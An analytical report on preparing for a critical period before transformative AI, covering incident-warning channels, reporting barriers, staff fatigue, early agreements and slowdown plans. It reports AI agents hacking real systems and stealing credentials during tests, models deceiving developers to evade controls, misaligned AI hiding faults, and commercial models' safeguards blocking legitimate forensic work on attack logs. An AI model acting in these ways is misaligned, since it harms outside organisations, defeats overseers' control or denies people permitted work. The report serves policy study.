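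The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. If an AI agent attacked one government's networks, that government could use the channel to ask whether the other knew about it before assuming the attack was deliberate. Players in the RAND games described earlier had this problem. Other lines between the two countries have a mixed record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line for AI would have the same weakness if officials needed political permission to answer it, so the two governments would do well to let technical staff use it without asking a minister.

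Informal contact is often the quickest channel. Staff move between AI companies and research groups, so many know someone at a rival they could call. The call takes minutes, but the caller may breach a confidentiality agreement, and the recipient may not be able to act on a warning they can't attribute. Personal contacts also leave out people outside the field, such as the staff of Services Australia.

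Almost all these channels are for accidents. The most important warning during crunch time might be that a developer's research has suddenly sped up. The Forum's agreement covers dangerous new abilities, and the European code requires forecasts of them, but no rule in the table sets a deadline for reporting such a speed-up.

### Why warnings stall

**Competition law** is a minor obstacle to sharing news of a software flaw. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber security information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A company comes closer to the coordination the law forbids if it tells rivals how fast its research is going, or that it will delay a model if they delay theirs. Lawyers are therefore likely to approve technical warnings and hesitate over warnings that could lead to a joint pause.

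**Liability** gives a company a reason to delay a warning, because the warning can be used as evidence against it. After OpenAI's disclosures, the Alabama attorney general's office sent it a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An Australian inquiry is examining whether prosecutors could charge the company. These are reasonable responses to a break-in, but they make it harder for a company's lawyers to approve an early warning that may turn out to be wrong.

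Describing an unfixed flaw publicly can help other attackers, so secrecy is sometimes useful. OpenAI didn't publicly name JFrog's software until 28 July, three weeks after it first reported a flaw to JFrog. But a developer may also want to hide how capable its unreleased model is, or how poorly it was watching that model.

**Unclear recipients** caused a delay in Australia. The country had a national cyber security centre, a cyber security coordinator and an AI Safety Institute, but OpenAI's email went to none of them. It went to an inbox that attracts hoaxes and that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The message described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found, so staff treated it as an ordinary vulnerability report and tested the weakness first.

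**Doubt about whether an event counts as an incident** delayed OpenAI on 27 June, when staff saw strange behaviour inside a test that was supposed to involve hacking. California law leaves similar doubts. It treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody is hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether it was a critical incident.

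OpenAI has since begun work on a protocol that will list which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is, and who decides whether to tell affected outsiders.

### What banks and airlines did

American banks set up a shared warning centre, FS-ISAC, in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged industries to share information about cyber attacks. Banks can report anonymously, and each message carries a colour label showing how widely it may be shared. When attackers flooded bank websites with traffic in 2012, banks that had already been attacked gave the others details to help them prepare. People in the industry credit the centre with limiting the disruption, but nobody has measured how much it helped.

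Congress passed a law in 2015 that protects companies from lawsuits and competition claims when they share details of cyber threats in the prescribed way. This protection did not guarantee that companies would share. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat details passed through the government's automatic system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important contributor had stopped taking part. The legal protection lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time.

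Aviation's system for sharing safety warnings followed a failure much like those of 2026. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

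The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and sends out alerts about the hazards they describe. Because the reports are voluntary, researchers can't use them to work out how common a mistake is or how many accidents the scheme has prevented. They do show that people will report in large numbers when the recipient can't punish them.

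For AI, a government testing institute with no power to fine anyone could collect reports of near misses, such as an agent that reached the internet and did nothing there. Removing names wouldn't work as well as it does in aviation, because only a handful of companies train the leading models and a few technical details would identify the source. Companies' willingness to report would therefore depend mainly on the promise not to penalise them. That promise should probably cover only near misses reported within days, since a company that could avoid penalties for an attack by reporting it would have less reason to prevent one.

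### Telling the public or only officials

Cotra favours publication because, as she told 80,000 Hours, she doubts that a small government office could raise an effective alarm by itself.

The 2026 cases mostly support her on accidents. OpenAI's staff already knew about the attack on Hugging Face from its public notice when they found the stolen passwords, which probably helped them make the connection. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach came after publicity about that attack. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. The news may have prompted them to look, or they may have already known and chosen that moment to disclose it. Outside researchers have traced further incidents, involving a disused German wiki and a library of software packages, to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged some of these only after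 others had reported them.

The case for confidentiality is that early statements can be wrong or help attackers, and that companies will report less if every report becomes a headline. Hugging Face had to correct its account because readers could have concluded that the attackers had also compromised Modal Labs, when they had used one of its customers as a stepping stone. A government may also need time to secure its systems. The Australian emails show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A public warning about research speed could push rivals to go faster.

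The AI Futures Project wants developers to keep officials informed about their internal capabilities so that the government can build expertise. It contrasts this with a company that keeps quiet until it has an AI that is a better researcher than any person, and then calls the president at midnight for help. Confidential reports would be enough, and they could include details that no company would publish. Their weakness is that the public has to trust officials to act on them.

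Confidentiality also lets a company decide for itself whether an incident is serious enough to report. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) ("They hid it in vain: OpenAI's awkward secret comes to light") describes an earlier break-in at OpenAI. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public, because the break-in hadn't affected customers' or partners' data. They judged it no threat to national security and didn't inform the FBI, although some employees feared that China might be trying to steal the company's technology. The executives may have been right, but nobody outside could check until the break-in became public more than a year later.

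Much of this disagreement is about timing, and different facts can have different deadlines. A developer could tell the affected organisation and one government office within a day, and publish a short notice within three days that says what happened, whether it is over and who should check their systems. Technical details could wait until the flaws are fixed. OpenAI took 36 days from its first disclosure to its full report, so six weeks seems a reasonable limit for a full report on a complicated case. OpenAI's reporting framework, published in September, puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Starting with a notice is right, but it would be easier to hold the company to a deadline in days.

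Developers have much less security reason to keep quiet about a sudden speed-up in research than about a software vulnerability, because a speed-up gives attackers no flaw to exploit. Their other reasons are mostly commercial, though disclosure could also speed up a race. A developer could limit that risk by telling officials at once and publishing a rough figure some weeks later, such as "research is running at about twice last year's pace".

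### What has to exist beforehand

None of the following takes long to arrange in a quiet month, but each would take days to improvise:

- Named contacts at every developer, evaluator and responsible agency, with a substitute for each. Suppose that a warning has to pass through four people, and each has a 90% chance of answering within the hour. It then gets through in time in about 66% of cases. If each person has a substitute who is equally easy to reach, that rises to 96%. The calculation assumes that absences are unrelated, so it is too optimistic for Christmas Day.
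- Secure lines that don't depend on the network under attack. In July the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's staff messaging platform and for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders who discuss their plans on the same systems may be telling the attacker. Separate phones and an agreed way to verify callers would also help staff tell a real warning from a hoax.
- Agreed terms, meaning a short list of events that always require a message, with examples, and a one-page form. The form should give the time of the event, say whether it is still going on, and tell the recipient what to look for. It should also have a box for "we aren't sure yet", so that doubt isn't a reason to wait.
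- Legal cover, including a statement from competition authorities on what rivals may tell each other, limited protection for prompt reports, and a clause in evaluators' contracts that lets them alert officials. Somebody should also keep a list of the dates on which any of this expires.
- Regular tests at awkward hours, which record how long it takes to reach a person who can act.

People who receive a warning also need to be able to check it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an openly available Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It now advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need one. Developers could help by approving known emergency teams in advance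 to use less restricted versions of their models.

The tests would take the least effort of anything on the list. Sending four messages a year to each of 20 contacts, at ten minutes per message, would take about 13 hours a year. A single test message to Services Australia's inbox before June might have shown that a warning could sit there for a day and a half, and the agency could have fixed that by giving developers a phone number.

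## How can key people keep their judgement through months of pressure?

A phone number helps only if the person who answers is fit to make a decision. In his 2021 post about the last stretch before transformative AI, Tyre predicted that the people doing the work would be tempted to keep going past the point where extra hours help, because so much would seem to depend on them. He also predicted that they would have to stay steady while facing terrifying stakes, and worried that some would fool themselves about the situation, become frantic or sink into depression.

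He advised people to find out now how much rest gives them the best results, instead of taking the least they can manage on. His only guesses for becoming steadier were meditation and studying people who had acted despite danger to their own lives. A reader suggested that armies may mostly pick steady people rather than train people to be steady, in which case AI groups should think early about whom they would put in charge.

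### What long hours produce

The best-known figures on long hours come from British munitions plants in the First World War, when the government suspended its limits on working time there and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. Investigators for a government committee recorded the workers' output. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed those records, including 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers at one large factory. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. After that each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour one.

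Working without a day off reduced output by about 10%, even when the total hours were the same. By Pencavel's estimates, a 70-hour week of seven ten-hour days produced slightly less than a 48-hour week of six eight-hour days. He may understate the damage, because the records cover only people well enough to turn up. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), he argued that a long week also harms the following week's work if people don't have time to recover.

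These thresholds can't be applied directly to AI research. The munitions workers did repetitive physical jobs, mostly for piece rates, and the investigators could count what they made. Researchers may have good ideas outside working hours, and their output has no obvious unit. The general pattern, in which extra hours add less and less output and eventually none, is more likely to carry over. The wartime committee also accepted that Sunday work could raise output for short, isolated periods. A developer dealing with a one-week emergency might therefore gain from very long days that would be self-defeating over a year.

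Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the company's AI staff that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity", according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. That is close to the hours at which the munitions workers' output peaked. But the last few hours before a peak add almost nothing, and one bad decision by someone who approves training runs can do more harm than those hours do good.

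### What short nights do to judgement

In a 2003 laboratory study of 48 healthy adults, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues randomly assigned 35 to spend four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks. The other 13 went without sleep for up to three nights. After two weeks, the six-hour group did about as badly on tests of attention and working memory as people who had missed a night's sleep, while the eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. The often-quoted comparison with two sleepless nights is the upper limit, as soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out. Both comparisons are less rigorous than the rest of the experiment because the researchers didn't choose the sleepless group at random.

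Subjects were largely unaware that they were getting worse. This is a problem for Tyre's advice, because people who judge how much rest they need by how they feel will probably settle on too little. They would need an outside measure, such as how many planted errors they catch when reviewing code.

The tests were simple, such as pressing a button as soon as a signal appeared, so they resemble watching for alerts at 3 a.m. much more than choosing a research direction. A 1999 study by Yvonne Harrison and James Horne came closer to executive work. Ten trained volunteers played a marketing game that required them to update their plans as new information arrived. After 32 to 36 hours without sleep, their performance collapsed because they stuck to old decisions and struggled to grasp that the situation had changed. Yet they did as well as usual on a test of critical reasoning. An exhausted executive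 might likewise follow every argument in a safety report and still fail to change course, much as threat rigidity would predict.

A study of ten people who missed one night of sleep is weak evidence about months of short nights. But *Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) also lists getting stuck on a line of thought among the effects of repeated short sleep, and a review by Goel, Rao and colleagues includes higher mental abilities among those that sleep loss affects most. Recovery is also uneven. In the experiment described in *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, people spent four hours a night in bed for five nights, then had one recovery night of varying length. Longer recovery nights restored mental speed and the ability to stay awake, but attention and mood didn't follow the same pattern.

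### Leading a long emergency

Public health officials during Covid-19 are among the best-studied people who had to make contested decisions for months. In a 2022 study of the pandemic's first eleven months in the United States, Julie Ward and colleagues found that 57% of responding local health departments had experienced harassment. They counted 222 officials who left their posts, 36% of them amid reports of harassment. That doesn't prove harassment drove them out, since some were due to retire and others had lost political arguments.

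Threats can also disrupt the work of someone who stays. In May 2021 a soldier who had threatened Marc Van Ranst, a Belgian virologist who advised his government, disappeared with weapons from a barracks. Van Ranst and his family had to move to a safe house for several weeks.

In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveyed about 26,000 American public health workers, and more than half reported recent suicidal thoughts or symptoms of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. The workers weren't a random sample, and most weren't leaders. Symptoms were more common among people who worked longer hours or couldn't take time off, and many of those who couldn't take time off said nobody could cover for them.

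These studies support Tyre's worry about distress and show that organisations lose experienced leaders in the middle of an emergency, but they don't measure judgement. Nobody seems to have compared the decisions officials made in the second month with those they made in the twelfth, so we can only guess how the pressure affected the judgement of those who stayed.

### Working conditions at AI developers

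No leading developer publishes its staff's working hours, so the evidence consists of public statements and interviews. The firmest reports come from people who gave their names. Hieu Pham left OpenAI in February 2026 after about seven months and wrote that he was burnt out, according to Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’*. In July Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, told colleagues that she was stepping down because of stress and poor health and could no longer keep up a start-up's pace. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026) ("Behind the AI race, workers' health becomes the new price") also mentions senior people at OpenAI and xAI who stepped back because of chronic illnesses, though nothing shows that overwork caused the illnesses.

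The figures for hours are less certain. Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported in *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. In August 2026 a former OpenAI employee told the BBC that they had worked about 70 hours a week, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that weeks could exceed 90 hours in sprints before a release, according to Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI*. Neither company responded to the BBC, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). The accounts agree, but people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters, and time-diary studies suggest that people who claim very long weeks tend to exaggerate them. The true average could be well below 70 hours.

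American law won't prevent very long working weeks, because it sets no general limit on adults' hours. The European Union limits the average week to 48 hours, as Realtid's *AI skulle ge mer fritid* ("AI was supposed to give more leisure") notes. Better AI tools may not shorten the weeks either. According to Digital Trends, unfinished research from the University of California, Berkeley, followed a 200-person technology company for eight months and found that employees who used AI worked faster, took on more, and let work spread into their breaks, often without a manager asking.

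Other people left because of what they thought the technology would do. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that one researcher had left OpenAI over ethical concerns and another Anthropic, partly to write poetry. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that he put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People who believe that and still work on AI are already under the strain Tyre described.

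Outside evaluators are under pressure too. The Financial Times reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that several staff of Britain's AI Security Institute had gone on sick leave with stress. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* ("AI company staff complain of stress from psychological pressure"), which relays the story, attributes the stress to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and to fear of the technology. A former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can make an organisation stressful and sometimes toxic.

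Spencer Greenberg surveyed people working on AI risk and other large problems, and discussed the results with 80,000 Hours. Of the 80 who answered, 59% reported burnout and 68% had trouble switching off from work. More than half said their difficulties had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. People who were struggling were probably more likely to answer, and some respondents worked on animal welfare or other causes. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, about half had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Part of the problem may therefore be insecure jobs and long hours, which employers can change more easily than the stakes of the work.

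### What other emergency services do

Hospitals have tested limits on working hours. In a 2004 trial in Boston, junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or longer than on one with shorter shifts. But in a 2020 trial at six American children's intensive care units, doctors made more serious errors when the long shifts were cut. Most units had not added enough doctors, so each doctor had more patients, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. An AI developer that capped hours without adding qualified people could get the same result, because its reviewers would be better rested but would have to rush through more alerts.

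Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, in which information gets lost. In a study published in 2014, doctors at nine children's hospitals learned to hand over patients in a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, what needs doing, what might go wrong, and a repeat-back by the doctor taking over. Medical errors fell by 23%, and the handovers took no longer. The study had no control group, so other changes may have helped. Someone handing over a training run could follow the same order and, under what might go wrong, list the results that should make the next person stop the run.

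American wildfire services rotate whole management teams, usually after 14 days, and the new team takes over with a written plan. This has become routine over decades, which is weak evidence that 14 days is the right length. A drawback is that each new team has to learn the fire. The munitions committee found that people who always worked nights produced much less, while those who switched between days and nights every week or fortnight produced about as much at night as by day.

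Organisations also name deputies. Economists found that Danish companies' profits fell when the chief executive was in hospital, particularly in industries that depend on skilled staff, but not when other senior managers were. That suggests companies should plan for a chief executive's absence, but doesn't show that a deputy would prevent the loss.

The evidence for psychological support depends heavily on the kind of support. A Cochrane review of trials found that a single debriefing session soon after a traumatic event didn't prevent post-traumatic stress. Longer-term counselling is harder to study, partly because it is confidential. AI developers' contracts may also forbid staff to discuss what is frightening them. A developer could state in writing what staff may tell a counsellor, or clear a few counsellors in advance to hear confidential information.

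Protection from harassment depends mostly on security and law. In 2021 Colorado made it a crime to publish health workers' personal details in order to threaten them, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. AI staff may need similar protection. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat of violence. Keeping decision-makers' names secret would make them safer, but safety rules often name one accountable person so that outsiders know whom to blame. A company could publish the names of a whole committee without saying how each member voted.

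### When nobody else can do the job

Duty limits, rotation and deputies only work if somebody else can take over. Suppose a developer needs a person on call around the clock who understands a new model well enough to decide whether to stop its training. Four such people would each cover 42 of the week's 168 hours, roughly an ordinary working week, but two would each cover 84, which is within the range that reporters describe at the leading labs. One person alone would have to leave the job uncovered while asleep or go without enough sleep.

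A shortage of experts weakens the other measures too. A counsellor may persuade an exhausted expert to take a month off, but nobody else can fill the post. When a safety review depends on one person, a threat against that person can stop it. The staff reserves described earlier can take over routine work, but a newcomer can't quickly replace somebody who has watched a model through months of training. The expert may also come to feel irreplaceable, which makes it harder to admit to being tired.

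An organisation can reduce its shortage of experts before crunch time by having a deputy make the real decisions one week in four, which would give the deputy 13 weeks of practice a year. For the first few months, the expert could privately record what they would have decided. If the two often disagreed, that would show the deputy needs more training or the expert has been getting something wrong. Sharing decisions this way slows work slightly, and a developer in a race may be unwilling to let more people see its most secret model.

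AI assistants could cover part of the gap, for instance by summarising the night's alerts. But a tired expert is probably more likely to accept an AI's summary without checking it, which is one way the unplanned handover described earlier could happen. The simplest way to find out which decisions depend on each key person is to send them away for a fortnight in a quiet month, with their phone switched off, and write down every decision that had to wait.

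## Is preparing for crunch time worth much, and what could defeat it?

Preparations for crunch time include sending a key expert away for two weeks, holding chips in reserve and drafting laws that nobody will vote for yet. These take effort away from work with more certain benefits. Supporters reply that some agreements are possible only early and that some problems can't wait for better AI. Critics doubt that the window will be long enough to use, that plans made now will suit the situation, or that anyone will keep to them in a race.

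### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The philosopher John Rawls argued that the fairest rules for a society are the ones people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew their own place in it. The forum post *the singularity is a veil of ignorance* applies this to AI, arguing that the more change people expect, the less they can predict their future position from their present one, so their own interests move closer to everyone's.

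The AI Futures Project relies on the same idea when it advises companies to settle now how they will make decisions about a dangerous model. A company that knows it is three months ahead will want rules that let the leader continue, while a company three months behind will want rules that hold the leader back. A company that could end up in either position has a reason to look for a rule it could accept in both.

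Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* applies the argument to the wealth that very advanced AI might create. Deals tend to reflect mutual benefit when they are made in shared ignorance and bargaining power when they are made later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares such deals to mutual insurance, using the example of the United States and China when each has an even chance of coming out ahead.

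Suppose two governments are racing to build transformative AI, each with an even chance of winning. To use invented numbers, the winner would get 99% of the world's resources and the loser 1%. If each government values every doubling of its share equally, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 10%. If they agree beforehand that the winner will share enough to make the split 80 to 20, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 40%. Both should sign that agreement, and each should still sign if it thinks its own chance of winning is anything below about 93%.

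The result depends on the governments disliking risk. A government that values every percentage point equally would gain nothing from the deal, since it expects an average of 50% either way, and one that mainly wants to dominate its rival would refuse. The winner would also have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to. Forethought also worries that people might sign away enormous amounts before they are wise enough to judge the terms. It suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal, capping the share of future resources they can stake, and letting courts or other bodies cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

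AI companies are only partly behind a veil of ignorance. They don't know which of them will be ahead, but they know they are all contenders, so they could agree on rules that are fair to one another but leave everyone else bearing most of the risk.

### Problems that can't wait for better AI

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some preparation is worth doing now, even if AI will soon do the same work faster, because some problems will arrive before AI that is both trustworthy and far more capable than people, and some solutions are possible only before then. For example, rules for claiming resources in space have to be set early. A country that reached the asteroids first could turn a temporary lead into a much larger permanent one, and would then have little reason to accept limits. Similarly, Russia increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s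 and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and it still benefits from that land today.

People would also have much less time to think about each change, which Forethought compares to living through a century of progress while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers would help only if people believed them, and people who have seen a lot of AI propaganda may distrust even good advice from an AI.

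Forethought itself expects AI to make some deals easier, which weakens the case for preparing them early. For example, two governments could let AI delegates exchange secrets, agree on terms, and then forget everything except the terms. If such AI is likely to arrive in time, negotiators can reasonably leave the details to it. Early work is more valuable when delay would change who holds power, or when people need years to build trust.

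Forethought also gives critics a good reason to doubt detailed plans. It imagines the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade, and accepts that nobody in 1925 could have come close to foreseeing many of the biggest ones. Detailed plans also fitted badly in the 2008 bank rescue and Britain's response to Covid-19, but the more general preparation was still useful.

### Does an early promise hold?

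In September 2023 Anthropic made a promise meant to bind it later: it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the dangers. The policy could be substantially loosened only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

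Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards by itself. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

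Anthropic learned partly through experience how hard it is to measure danger, but it already had strong rivals in 2023. Writing the rule early made it easier to adopt but no easier to keep, because by 2026 a pause would have meant giving up far more revenue and a better position in the race. Forethought describes the general problem as a race to the bottom, in which whoever takes the most shortcuts gets ahead and more careful competitors lower their standards to keep up.

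Still, a company's promises are an imperfect guide to its behaviour. Anthropic paused some of its riskier work within months of dropping its 2023 pledge, though only in response to incidents. Those pauses lasted weeks, while the pledge could have required Anthropic to stop until its safeguards caught up.

A promise to stop if named rivals also stop would avoid Anthropic's main objection, because it wouldn't bind a company whose rivals carried on. For this to work, each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and competition authorities would have to allow the arrangement. The checks take much longer to prepare than the promise.

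### Does being ready lead to better results?

The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, ranked 195 countries by how well they had prepared for a pandemic, including how well they could detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second, and both later had very high death tolls from Covid-19.

Early studies of Covid-19 found that a high preparedness score gave countries no protection, and some found that better-prepared countries had more deaths. But high-scoring countries tend to have older populations, who are much more likely to die of the disease. They also test more people and record more of their deaths, whereas a country with few laboratories can report few deaths even in a severe epidemic.

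In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) and compared each country's total with what its age structure would predict. After adjusting for national income, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Some of the researchers had helped create the index, so independent confirmation would be useful. The result disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported deaths.

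A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries had also adjusted for age and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. Together, the studies make it plausible that readiness helped somewhat, but they don't show it firmly. They also suggest that capacity on paper did little good where people wouldn't use it or follow advice.

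Ranking AI developers by reported incidents would be misleading, because a company with good monitoring will find and report more incidents than a company that isn't looking. For a while, the better-prepared company may seem more dangerous. A useful ranking would have to estimate unreported incidents, for instance through drills with planted alerts.

### If the window lasts days or never opens

Cotra associates the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the view that developers could rather suddenly go from systems like today's to one as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Nobody would have time to call up reserves or pass a law. If so, preparing to respond during the window is nearly useless, and effort should go into preventing such a system or into safeguards that are always on. The gradual doublings described earlier are a reason to think a longer window is more likely,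 but they rest on a model of research that nobody has tested at that speed.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to redesign their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electricity, since owners had to reorganise the buildings and train the workers. On this view, there is no crunch time to prepare for, and restricting powerful AI to a few trusted hands could do harm by concentrating power and making society more fragile.

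Their argument is more convincing for hospitals and courts than for AI developers, who can start using their own tools the day they finish them. It still matters for the window, since a developer may need customers in the wider economy to pay for the next generation of chips.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change and people who expect fast change start from different periods of history. The first group points to about 150 years of roughly 2% annual growth in the richest economies, which continued through electricity, television and computers. The second looks back 10,000 years and sees growth accelerating, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. Each group also explains away the other's view, the first by saying that people always expect a revolution and the second by saying that sceptics always assume bottlenecks without checking how tight they are. This is why more argument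 has changed few minds, and why she wants more measurements of how much AI speeds up real work.

She has also noticed that the two sides may want similar speeds. Enthusiasts who expect AI's benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread would like to cut that to 35, while people who expect an upheaval within a year or so would like to stretch it to ten.

Some preparation is useful whether or not crunch time comes. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which includes reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against hackers. A funder that keeps a reserve for crunch time can spend it later if the period never comes, though other projects will have gone without the money in the meantime. Emergency powers are harder to justify on these grounds, because a government could misuse a power to shut down AI systems even if no catastrophe was ever close.

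### Does planning for a race make it easier to accept?

If companies and researchers publish schedules for checking a new model in 14 days, that may start to look like a reasonable amount of time. Executives could point to the schedule when someone asks them to slow down, and researchers who might have argued for a slowdown would be busy making the schedule work.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, now puts most of its effort into a different plan. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes what the group thinks people should do. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, also from July 2026, focused on the pace of development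 too.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues against relying on a sprint because he thinks nobody could solve alignment in three months. A capable, misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't count on quick feedback. There may be several new kinds of AI between now and superintelligence, each needing its own training runs, and developers may have to stop and restart more than once. Safety measures also take time. He expects the work to take more than a year, and doubts that people would finish in ten years without AIs helping with the research.

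The plan for a sprint supports his pessimism. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a rough draft supplement to the scenario, a responsible developer with a lead of one to 12 months should keep going until its AI is just capable enough to take over safety research. It should then pause and spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. Pausing at that point yields more safety work per month than pausing earlier, but getting there is riskier. The draft says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome, and that real companies will probably behave less sensibly than the plan recommends.

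Plan A's writers give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes it as a story in which America makes only good choices. One reader of the announcement objected that politicians see AI and China as separate issues. The reader thought that if an American president did come to believe in the danger, the government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands.

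Whether preparing for a sprint does more harm than good depends on how much safer it makes the sprint and how much more likely. Suppose the risk is 15% under a slowdown, which is Kokotajlo's figure, and 50% in an unprepared sprint, and that a sprint is 80% likely. The overall risk is then 43%. If preparation cuts the sprint's risk to 40%, it is worthwhile even if it makes a sprint certain. If it cuts the risk only to 47%, it does net harm once it raises the chance of a sprint above 87.5%. Nobody has measured either effect, but the objection is strongest against preparations that add little safety and a lot of reassurance.

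Cotra replies that the same preparation also helps people know what to do during a pause. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September fits this, because the company used the time to find and fix weaknesses in its systems. Without such preparation, a pause might end with the same problems unsolved and more chips available. Kokotajlo worries that if a deal collapsed after several years, developers could restart the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A would therefore require countries to destroy the data centres they had built since signing.

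A slowdown needs preparation that a sprint doesn't. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building and testing this hardware now, along with tools for auditing a company without exposing its secrets. He also pictures hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, and someone could draw up a list of them this year. American and Soviet staff had this kind of contact during the Second World War, even though the two countries still spied on each other.

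### What would pay off in 1, 6, 12 and 36 months

The lead-time test can show which preparations suit which window. In this example, an unprepared world takes three months to recognise that crunch time has begun and two more to decide on each measure. A prepared world, where developers report their research speed and most decisions are made in advance, takes one month to recognise it and half a month to decide on each measure. Some of the lead times are based on earlier cases, such as Anthropic's reassignment of engineers and the FRONTIER Act's deadline for licensing rules. The figures for the slowdown and the factories are guesses.

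| Measure | Works after, unprepared | Works after, prepared | Months gained, 1-month window | 6-month | 12-month | 36-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run by an agreed procedure | 5.5 months | 1.5 months | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Move staff to safety work | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Test a new model thoroughly | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| License outside assessors | 14 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
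| Verify a slowdown by the US and China | 29 | 10.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| Build factories for protective equipment | 35 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.5 |

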